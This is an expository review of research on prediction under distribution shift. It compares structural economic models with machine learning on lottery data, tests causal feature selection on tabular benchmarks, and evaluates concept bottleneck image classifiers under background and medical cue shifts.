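With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, a 1 percent chance counts as about 6 percent, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. The data determine the four parameters α, β, γ and δ. The two machine learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, use the same three numbers for each lottery but no theory. Kernel regression bases its predictions on the answers to similar lotteries.

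Within a single pool, both machine learning methods had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. Prospect theory's error was only slightly higher than the random forest's, at 1.06 times on average, while expected utility's was 1.21 times.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one pool and scored it on another. They call the resulting error the *transfer error*. Some pools are harder to predict than others, because their members disagree more about the same lottery, so the more useful measure is

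normalised transfer error = error on pool B after fitting to pool A ÷ lowest error of any of the models when fitted to pool B itself

A value of 1 means that the model matched the best achievable error despite being fitted to different people, and a value of 2 means that its error was twice the best achievable. A third measure, *transfer deterioration*, instead divides the model's error by the same model's error when fitted to pool B. It shows how much a user would gain by collecting new data and refitting.

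There are 44 × 43, or 1,892, ways to choose a training pool and a different test pool. These are the 5th and 95th percentiles across all of them:

| Model | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration | Transfer error (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 | 2.56–16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 | 2.46–15.99 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 | 2.71–31.39 |
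| Kernel regression | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 | 2.75–33.62 |

All four models transfer almost perfectly in their best cases but differ in their bad ones. The 95th percentile of the normalised error is 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. It is lowest for expected utility, at 2.14, even though that model was the least accurate within a pool.

These ranges also serve as forecasts for a 45th pool. If a model trains on one of n pools, the range contains its error on a new pool with a probability of at least

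2 × 0.95 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) − 1

which is 81 percent for 44 pools. The guarantee assumes that the new pool comes from the same population of pools as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues also allowed for a new pool from a different population, and prospect theory still had the lower worst-case upper limit.

The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was more than 30 times as large. The choice of method therefore matters less for getting the lowest error in a typical new population than for avoiding very large errors. *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's authors that includes a later version of the work, calls the result "suggestive evidence" that the in-domain lead of machine learning does not reliably carry over.

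### Why the gap vanishes when the lotteries are the same

The 30 country samples provide a direct test of whether the random forest transferred poorly because of its flexibility. A flexible model might learn quirks of one group, such as a fondness for prizes that contain the digit 8, and wrongly apply them to another. All the country samples used the same 27 lotteries, except one, which used 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on these samples alone, the ranges of transfer error for the economic and machine learning models were indistinguishable. People in different countries value the same lottery differently, and this mechanism shift hurt all the models about equally.

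The economic models' advantage depended instead on covariate shift, here a change in which lotteries people had to value. An example from Andrews and colleagues shows why. In it, the training data contain only one lottery, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. Expected utility fits this value exactly with the right degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. In a second population that values the same lottery at $4, both models still predict $3 and are wrong by $1. A third population is given a new lottery, with a 10 percent chance of $20 and a 90 percent chance of $10, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10.

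More data on the first lottery would not help the tree, because it lacks the economic model's built-in assumption that people value lotteries consistently by their prizes and probabilities. If people in the third population had chosen by a quite different rule, that assumption would have led the economic model to wrong predictions.

Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's error from the lotteries, without any information about how people had valued them. Guessing the same ratio every time gave a mean squared error of 2.57. A model that used features of the training and test lotteries reduced this to 0.76, so most of the variation in the ratio depended on which lotteries the experimenters had chosen.

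Whether the larger prize varied in the training pool was the best single predictor of how the random forest compared with prospect theory. In three pools it didn't vary. When the models trained on one of those, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For the other pools the average was 1.4 times, which still favours prospect theory, but by much less. The three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7 percent, which is enough to affect the 95th percentiles. Much of the gap between 2.62 and 6.42 may therefore come from experiments that never varied the prizes. Few people would knowingly train a flexible model on such data and then use it for other prizes.

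### Which changes favoured the structural model

Economic structure helped most when the inputs moved outside the range of the old data but people still made choices in the same way. Training on a wider range of data reduces this advantage. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools at a time instead of one, the random forest's errors varied considerably less, although the economic models still did better.

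The cost of imposing a theory matters as much as the kind of change. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a way to measure it that she developed with Drew Fudenberg and others. The *completeness* of a model is

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

The error of a flexible algorithm trained on enough data can approximate the lowest achievable error. A model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that it captures. Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete for valuing simple lotteries, so a theory of risk loses little accuracy in familiar conditions, and even a modest gain in robustness makes it worthwhile. By contrast, if the random forest represents the best achievable accuracy after the hospital closures, the economic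 model captures only 11.0 of the 17.8 points between the naive rule and the forest, a completeness of 62 percent. A model this far behind needs a very large change in conditions to catch up with the forest, and only the change at Sumter came close to being large enough.

A closure is also a fairly easy change for machine learning, because the remaining hospitals are all in the old data. Predicting what happens when a new hospital opens would be much harder. Raval and colleagues point out that the economic model would need only one assumption, about the new hospital's quality, and could calculate the rest from travel times. A random forest would need a separate assumption for each of hundreds of groups in thousands of trees. The BART rail system and the Mexican school subsidy were also missing from the earlier data, so only a structural model could use that data to forecast their effects.

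Structural models had no such advantage when something their equations held fixed changed, as with the airlines' costs and the doctors who left NYU Langone. They also had no advantage when only people's preferences differed, as in the country samples. A small amount of data from the new population might have helped there, but a new theory of choice would not have.

A forecaster who cannot tell which kind of change is coming can combine the two approaches. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data from a structural model of option prices, then on real prices. The network priced options substantially better than either the structural model or a network trained only on real data. Its advantage was especially large when real data were scarce, when markets were unstable, and when the structural model was only slightly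 wrong, which is the hardest of the three conditions to check in advance.

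## Causal features tested on real shifts in tabular data

Most prediction tasks in machine learning have no established theory to build into a model, unlike choices between lotteries. Nastl and Hardt tested the mildest constraint, limiting which inputs a model may use, on 16 such tasks. A model restricted to causes was not more accurate in new conditions than a model that used every available feature on any of the 16.

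### How the test worked

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Josh Gardner and colleagues released in 2023. Each task splits its data into domains, such as regions or types of health insurance, and keeps at least one domain for testing. Six of the 16 tasks are as follows:

| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
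| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body weight | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| High income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | Region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for the intensive-care data, the advice of a medical practitioner. The wider "arguably causal" set contains the causal features, those that the outcome might also influence, and those whose effect is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the strict causal set has four features: education, sex, marital status, and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Marital status is included because research has linked marital stress to diabetes. Weight, diet, exercise, income and other features bring the wider set to 17. The six anti-causal features include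 high blood pressure, high cholesterol, past strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a strong reason to buy. The remaining two features, state and year of survey, are in neither the wider set nor the anti-causal set.

They then trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set of features, including gradient boosting, neural networks for tabular data and methods meant to resist distribution shift. For each kind, they tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. For each set of features, they reported the models that no other model beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. This last step uses the out-of-domain results, but for every set of features, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them.

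### What restricting the inputs cost

Models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strict causal set on every task in both settings. On seven tasks, the models with only the strict set predicted the more common outcome for essentially everyone.

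The size of the loss varied widely. In Nastl and Hardt's plots for diabetes, accuracies for all the feature sets lie between about 87.2 and 87.8 percent in-domain and between about 82.5 and 83.5 percent out-of-domain, so the choice of features made a difference of about one percentage point at most. For income, accuracies range from about 70 to 80 percent in-domain and from about 60 to 80 percent out-of-domain. Accuracy is a poor measure for diabetes because most people don't have it, so a model that never predicts it is usually right. But the findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

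Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, give exact figures for the same three sets of features, though they don't specify which tasks the figures cover. These are the results for XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting (accuracies in percent, differences in percentage points):

| Features | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Shift gap | Predictive cost | Robustness gain |
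|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | −8.2 | – | – |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | −8.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | −11.3 | 4.0 | −7.1 |

The strict set lowered accuracy by 4 points in familiar conditions and 7 in new ones. The wider set barely lowered accuracy but did not improve it. With a simpler neural network, the wider set raised accuracy in new conditions from 73.3 to 73.8 percent but lowered it in familiar conditions by 1.7 points. It therefore improves the network's overall accuracy only if more than three-quarters of future cases come from the new conditions. XGBoost with all the features was more accurate than either version of the network in both settings.

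Causal features also did not reduce the fall in accuracy between domains (the shift gap). Nastl and Hardt found that in seven tasks the gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the strict causal set. The strict set had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, the misleading case described earlier. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the gap with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the gap with all features.

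Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better in-domain than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. A simple possible explanation is that anti-causal features carry information about whatever the known causes leave unexplained, as the effect of the outcome did in the earlier break-even example.

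Misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal probably doesn't explain these results. Nastl and Hardt removed features from the causal sets one at a time, added features to the wider sets, and tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. Only one task had subsets that clearly beat the full set. That task was to predict whether a student at a new school would answer an online question correctly on the first attempt, and every subset that did better lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly. But the mix of skills differed greatly between schools, so the models may have had to extrapolate to skills they had rarely seen, and knowing that a variable is a cause doesn't help much with that.

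### Missing causes and shifts that are not interventions

The theorem about causal predictors assumes that the model includes every direct cause of the outcome, and the strict sets clearly omit some. For deaths in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so the model has no information about the patient's illness. Its poor accuracy is evidence against using only indisputable causes, but little evidence about how a model with all the causes would perform.

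The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, since Nastl and Hardt hoped they would contain every cause in the data. But no dataset contains every cause, and the way the benchmark defines its domains can make this worse. In the blood pressure task, the new domain consists of people who are overweight or obese. Body weight affects blood pressure but is not among the 18 features. Moving to the new domain therefore changes a direct cause that is missing from the model's inputs, and two people with the same recorded features may face different risks. The unemployment task has the same problem, because education separates the domains and is not an input.

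These are not interventions on the inputs, which is what the theorem protects against. A move from one region to another can change the inputs, the hidden causes and the mechanism all at once. Invariant causal prediction gives some direct evidence of this. Nastl and Hardt could run it on six tasks, and in four of them it rejected every subset of the features. No choice of inputs, causal or otherwise, passed its test of stability across the training domains. (The test may be too strict for such data. With more than 100,000 people in a sample, it can detect changes too small to matter for prediction.)

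Nastl and Hardt accept that their findings do not contradict the theory, and say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. In simulations, they shifted the outcome, its causes, its effects and various hidden factors by increasing amounts. Using all the features worked best except when there was a strong shift in the effects alone.

They also suggest why ordinary training does so well. If each domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the outcome depends on the features in the same way everywhere, then the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in every domain. A model that has learned these predictions needs no correction, and gradient boosting often comes close to learning them on tables with few columns. But this explanation covers only covariate shift, and the rejections by invariant causal prediction suggest that some of the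 tasks also involve mechanism shift.

### When the causes are the unstable part

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest performance gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. Nastl and Hardt had published scores for how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. They had classed many of the highest-scoring features as causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. The relation barely changed for many non-causal features. A model using all features therefore had more information that stayed stable across domains than a model restricted to causal features.

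Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the features or missed hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome. They object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether features were stable before calling them causal. The objection is fair if the study is treated as a test of the theory. It is weaker if the study is treated as a test of practice, because people who choose variables from their knowledge of a subject often have no data from the new domain with which to check stability. If they did, they could select the stable features directly without knowing which were causes. A single cause can also have a different relation to the outcome in each region even when the causes taken together have a stable one.

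To show when causal features would win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data in which x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and

y = ax + s × br + noise

In training s is 1. If it stays at 1, the model with all the features is more accurate, and if it becomes −1, the causal model is. A complete reversal is not necessary, though. If r is a single variable with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to x, and the noise also has a variance of 1, the mean squared errors are

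all features: 1 + (1 − s)²b²

causal feature only: 1 + s²b²

The causal model is better once s falls below one half, which means that the relation has lost half its strength. (As written, the equation makes r an input to y as well, so the example is really about stable and unstable features, whether or not they are causes.)

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome and differ between domains. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with higher values of X tend to have lower values of Y. A model trained on the pooled data with X as its only input learns that Y falls as X rises. Invariant risk minimization and two other methods designed for distribution shift behaved similarly. Adding a variable that reflects the hidden factor improved predictions in new environments, even though that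 variable had no effect on Y.

This fits what happened when Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time. Predictions of food stamp receipt got worse without a person's relationship to the head of the household, and predictions of sepsis got worse without the identity of the hospital. Neither feature is an obvious cause, but the first may reflect a family's circumstances and the second the kinds of patients a hospital treats. Removing such variables because they are only correlated with the outcome may discard the best available substitute for a cause missing from the data.

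### Training methods that look for causes

Researchers had already tested whether algorithms could find stable relations without a person choosing the inputs. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks with a common procedure for tuning and comparing methods. The methods they tested included invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between training environments. No method systematically beat ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. The TableShift benchmark gave similar results for tabular data in 2023. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) cites two more large comparisons, from 2022 and 2024, in which such methods often did no better than simple baselines.

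Nastl and Hardt also tested five causal training methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features, and the methods' accuracy usually fell between that of the strict and the wider causal sets. The methods may have found roughly the features a person would have chosen. Nastl and Hardt note that the methods may simply predict poorly, and results from Reddy and colleagues suggest this. Invariant risk minimization had an accuracy of 67.7 percent in-domain and 65.5 percent out-of-domain, against 83.7 and 80.9 percent for an ordinary neural network. Its accuracy dropped 0.6 points less under shift but was about 15 points lower out-of-domain.

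Algorithms for identifying causes did no better. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links by checking which variables remain related when others are held fixed, proposed causes in only four of 14 tasks. It labeled high blood pressure a cause of diabetes, although the influence mainly runs the other way. Another algorithm proposed being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

Kostin and colleagues give two general reasons for this record. Data from a few domains usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even the correct invariant features may predict poorly where the model will be used. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) addresses both problems by searching for features that give errors that are low on average and vary little between environments. It reports better out-of-domain predictions than competing methods on several real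 tables. If that result holds up, it is evidence for choosing features by their measured stability, not for choosing features that people believe to be causes.

### Tabular foundation models

Since these benchmarks appeared, *tabular foundation models* have become strong competitors to gradient boosting. Developers train these models in advance on an enormous number of tables. Given a new table with labelled rows, the models predict the outcome for other rows without further training. Developers generate many of the training tables from random structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some noise. The training data therefore covers a great many causal systems, but the models aren't given information about which columns in the new table are causes.

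In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the new domains. Models that did better in-domain generally did better out-of-domain too, as was true of older methods in the original TableShift study. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models have no special robustness and that the kind of data they were trained on makes little difference. The second conclusion is doubtful because the paper groups models by training data inconsistently. For example, it counts Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data but also describes TabFM's training data as synthetic.

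Some recent work has instead looked at which people a model fails. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN, one of the best-known foundation models, within and across three American states. These are the average results in percent:

| Model | Same state, all people | Same state, worst group | New state, all people | New state, worst group |
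|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 79.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| With the stronger adaptation | 79.9 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 |

TabPFN lost only 1.5 points on average when moved to a new state, while its worst group was already 13 points below the average in the original state. The adaptation, which trains for the worst-off group without restricting the model to causes, raised that group's accuracy by more than 12 points in new states with no loss of predictive performance. Causal features would therefore have to outperform methods like this as well as ordinary training.

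Developers have also started to include shifts in the artificial training data. *TAFFY* (2026) draws cases from a structural causal model and then changes how often each kind of case appears. For instance, a mild shift in the outcome changes an even split to about 72 to 28. But the causal graph and the mechanisms stay the same, so the procedure prepares the model for a different mix of cases, which is easier to handle than an intervention or a new eligibility rule.

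### Where causal features ought to help

Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods now bear the burden of proof and should produce real benchmark datasets where the methods succeed. This seems reasonable when choosing a model for ordinary tabular data, since using only causal features measurably reduces accuracy and nobody has shown a consistent benefit. But their argument would be a poor reason to abandon causal models for predicting the effects of interventions, because none of the 16 tasks includes an intervention.

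Medicine should be a good place to look for such datasets, but there have been few comparisons. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to build clinical models that keep their accuracy in new populations. The database search found 1,761 articles, but the final review included only 18 papers. About half of the 18 used causal reasoning. Ploddi and colleagues call for researchers to compare the methods on simulated and real data.

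Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical examples. In the first, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care and the treatment worked. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Asthma did affect survival through the treatment it led to, so choosing causal features would not have been enough to prevent this mistake, and the model also needed to represent the treatment.

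The second example is more encouraging for human-specified variables. Researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models remained accurate when experts had first grouped the entries into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one variable. The benefit may have had little to do with causes, because the new system changed how the hospital recorded a patient's condition, and the experts' variables did not depend on those details.

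Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by building the system themselves. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, with known causal graphs that were checked in additional experiments. Researchers can change an actuator or a sensor setting and record what happens, knowing exactly which part of the system they altered. Tests on the devices confirmed that prediction methods lose accuracy under such shifts. In the light-tunnel experiment described earlier, relying on every sensor and relying on an incomplete causal diagram were both mistakes.

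Users may also be able to collect a few labelled cases from the new domain, and Kostin and colleagues study what causal knowledge adds when they can. A researcher who isn't sure which inputs are invariant can train one model on each plausible set, using the old data, then use the new cases to choose between the models. If the best model's mean squared error in the new domain is lower than the others' by Δ, the number of new cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, so an advantage of 0.5 takes about a tenth as many cases to detect as an advantage of 0.05. They prove that no method can reliably do better than this, and that large shifts in a linear system produce large values of Δ. Causal knowledge is then most useful for drawing up a short list of models, which the researcher can choose from after seeing how conditions have changed.

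## Image classifiers forced through named concepts

The tests on tables could only restrict a model to columns that someone had already recorded. With images, people can name the concepts they would look for, such as a red wing or fluid around a lung, and train a network to detect them and classify the image from them. These bottlenecks have sometimes raised out-of-domain accuracy by more than 40 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. They help when the training images contain a misleading cue that the named concepts leave out, but do harm when new conditions make those concepts hard to recognise.

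### How to build and train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues turned ordinary image classifiers into bottlenecks by resizing one layer to have one unit per named variable and adding a penalty for units whose values differed from the human labels. The layers up to and including that one serve as g, which estimates the variables, and the later layers serve as f.

They compared three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits g to the human labels and fits f to the true values of the variables, so f first encounters g's imperfect estimates when the model is in use. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way but then fits f to g's estimates, so f can learn to give less weight to a variable that g estimates badly. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

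sum over images of [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j) ]

L_Y measures the error in the outcome y, and L_j measures the error in the j-th variable, whose human label is c_j. With λ close to zero this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can adjust g's estimates to help predict the outcome, so a unit labelled "wing colour" may encode other information too. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of this in jointly trained models.

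### The cost in familiar conditions

A bottleneck doesn't always reduce in-domain accuracy. On the knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. The sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple linear case that has d inputs and k named variables. With a large training set, the independent bottleneck's excess error, which is the part due to limited data, is at most this fraction of the ordinary model's:

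((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the outcome and in the variables. With 10 variables, 100 inputs and a tenth as much noise variance in the variables as in the outcome, the fraction is 0.18. If both are equally noisy, it rises to 0.55. Named variables therefore help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the outcome.

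In chest X-rays the disease causes the visible findings, so the named variables are effects of the outcome. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built this direction into their model. A radiologist marked which of 11 findings each disease can produce. The model then gives each finding the probability

1 − (1 − ℓ) × product of (1 − η) over the diseases present

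Here η is the chance that a disease produces the finding, and ℓ is the chance that something else does. If ℓ is 0.05 and the patient has two diseases with η of 0.6 and 0.3, the finding appears with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.73. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the estimated findings.

Its ROC-AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned the links from data, 0.736 for a standard bottleneck and 0.683 for an ordinary network. The comparison probably favours the bottlenecks, because Rafferty and colleagues extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports. All the images also came from one dataset, so these are in-domain results.

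### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

When Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on identifying 200 species of bird, the bottlenecks misidentified between 19.9 and 24.3 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. The dataset has 11,788 photographs with labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Individual labels were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the majority label for each attribute, and kept 112 attributes.

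To test robustness, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training images each species had its own randomly chosen type of place. In the test images they shuffled the places, so that a cuckoo which had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop. The errors were as follows (in percent):

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Attribute error, original photographs | Attribute error, shuffled backgrounds |
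|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 62.7 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The robustness gain was 13 to 15 percentage points. During training, the background perfectly predicted the species, and the ordinary network relied on it. The background was much less useful for predicting any one attribute, because species that share an attribute, such as black wings, each appeared against a different type of background.

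The loss in predictive performance is probably larger than 2.4 to 6.8 points for this task, because those figures come from the original photographs. On new images with the training backgrounds, the ordinary network could have used the background and would probably have made fewer mistakes.

The bottlenecks still misidentified almost half the birds. An attribute error of 7 percent means about eight wrong attributes per bird. Only about one attribute in ten is present on average, so a model that predicted "no" every time would have an error of roughly 10 percent. Every bird of a species has the same list of attributes, so a model with the correct list should identify nearly all the birds. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from g, which had probably learned to use the background to some extent.

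Margeloiu and colleagues found other signs that g may not use the parts of the image people expect. They mapped which pixels most affected each estimate in models trained on the original photographs. The estimate of wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the estimate of leg colour depended on areas away from the leg. They warn that such maps may not suit bottlenecks.

Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the attributes as a side task, without making its species prediction depend on them. It had the lowest error on the original photographs, at 16.2 percent, so the attribute labels are useful even without a bottleneck. The background test did not include this network, so we can't tell whether the robustness came from the bottleneck or just from the labels.

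### Medical images with a cue that reverses

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) included such a control in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, a later study of X-rays and skin images. They built ten datasets, each with two diagnoses and one misleading cue. In one, every training X-ray of a collapsed lung comes from one sex and every training X-ray of fluid around the lung comes from the other, and the test set reverses the pairing. The cues in the other four X-ray datasets are age, race, whether the patient was standing or lying down, and which of two collections the image came from. The cues in the five skin datasets are sex, age, skin colour, body part and hospital.

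Their model, KnoBo, is a bottleneck of 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the X-ray shows ground-glass opacity. They built it in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4, read passages from medical papers and turned them into questions that someone could answer by looking at the image.
2. For each question, another language model labelled about 2,000 written reports from a separate collection of images. Yang and colleagues used these labels to train a small detector, which works on the output of a frozen image network.
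3. They trained a linear layer to predict the diagnosis from the detectors' answers. A penalty pulls each weight towards +1 or −1, depending on whether a language model judged that the finding makes the diagnosis more or less likely.

The variables therefore come from human medical writing, but a language model selected them. Two medical students rated a sample of the questions at 3.7 to 3.8 out of 4 for relevance. They gave lower ratings for how easily someone could check the answer in the image (2.8 for X-rays and 3.2 for skin images).

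The table gives average accuracies in percent. "No planted cue" refers to ten further datasets with ordinary random splits.

| Model | X-rays, in-domain | X-rays, out-of-domain | X-rays, no planted cue | Skin, in-domain | Skin, out-of-domain | Skin, no planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| DenseNet, fully trained | 93.2 | 20.9 | 66.0 | 90.6 | 50.3 | 71.0 |
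| Linear classifier on a frozen transformer | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Same medical knowledge, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Bottleneck with a residual path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| Bottleneck built separately for each dataset | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

(The 70.5 is the published average for KnoBo, but the five published results behind it average 71.9.)

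Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 17 percent means the transformer was mostly following the cue. When the cue was the collection an X-ray came from, the transformer learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease, and its accuracy was 99.9 percent in-domain and 0.1 percent out-of-domain.

KnoBo was less accurate than the transformer on in-domain images, by 7.0 points on X-rays and 9.6 on skin images, but more accurate when the cue was reversed, by 41.8 and 22.9 points respectively. By these figures, KnoBo has the higher average accuracy if the cue reverses in more than about 14 percent of future X-rays or 30 percent of future skin images. Complete reversals like these are an extreme test, however, and a model can score higher in-domain by using the cue.

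The datasets without a planted cue are a better guide to any loss of accuracy in ordinary use. On these, KnoBo was 2.9 points more accurate than the transformer for X-rays and 6.2 points less accurate for skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the skin result to poorer training data for the detectors. No large collection of skin images with written reports existed, so they had a language model write the image descriptions.

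### How much the bottleneck itself contributed

The control without a bottleneck used the same labelled findings as KnoBo. Yang and colleagues trained the image network to match images with the findings they contain, then trained a linear classifier on all the network's features. The classifier did not have to work through the 150 answers. Comparing it with the other models splits KnoBo's robustness gain into three parts (in percentage points):

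| Change | X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the image network from learning from the images with the cue | +13.7 | +4.5 |
| Teach it the medical findings | +24.4 | +7.0 |
| Make every prediction pass through the findings | +3.7 | +11.4 |
| Total | +41.8 | +22.9 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck contributed less than a tenth of the gain. On skin images it contributed half, but mostly because of one dataset, in which the cue was the hospital. KnoBo's accuracy on that dataset was 77.5 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for the control. Across the other four skin datasets, KnoBo's lead averaged only 3.6 points.

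The bottleneck also made its largest difference on X-rays when the cue was the source of the image, with 52.3 percent accuracy against 31.8. This is probably because a hospital's equipment can leave traces throughout an image that the medical questions don't cover. A classifier with access to all the features can still use those traces, while the 150 answers leave most of them out. The answers do reveal age, however, because many findings become more common as people get older. When age was the cue in X-rays, KnoBo's accuracy was 38.8 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing and 15 points below the control.

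This comparison doesn't fully isolate the bottleneck's effect, because KnoBo also has the penalty on its final weights and the control doesn't. Removing that penalty lowered KnoBo's overall score, averaged over the datasets with and without planted cues, by 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 on skin images. On X-rays without a planted cue, KnoBo was 6.1 points more accurate than the control, so the bottleneck may have preserved accuracy that the control lost when it learned the findings.

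A bottleneck can easily lose its benefit, as happened in two of the other models. One used KnoBo's 150 questions but added a residual path, a second predictor with direct access to the image features. Its out-of-domain accuracy was within 0.1 points of the plain linear classifier's for both types of image. The other chose its questions separately for each dataset, using the training images that contained the cue. It did little better than the linear classifier on X-rays and slightly worse on skin images. Both models also used cruder detectors than KnoBo, which could partly explain why KnoBo did better.

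The medical papers mattered less. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without reading them, average accuracy on the datasets with planted cues fell from 74.3 to 72.9 percent for X-rays and barely changed for skin images.

### Noise, blur and dead pixels

Cameras and sensors also produce poor images that contain no misleading cue. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three bottlenecks on images with ten types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and missing pixels. All three use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained everything on clean images and corrupted only the test images.

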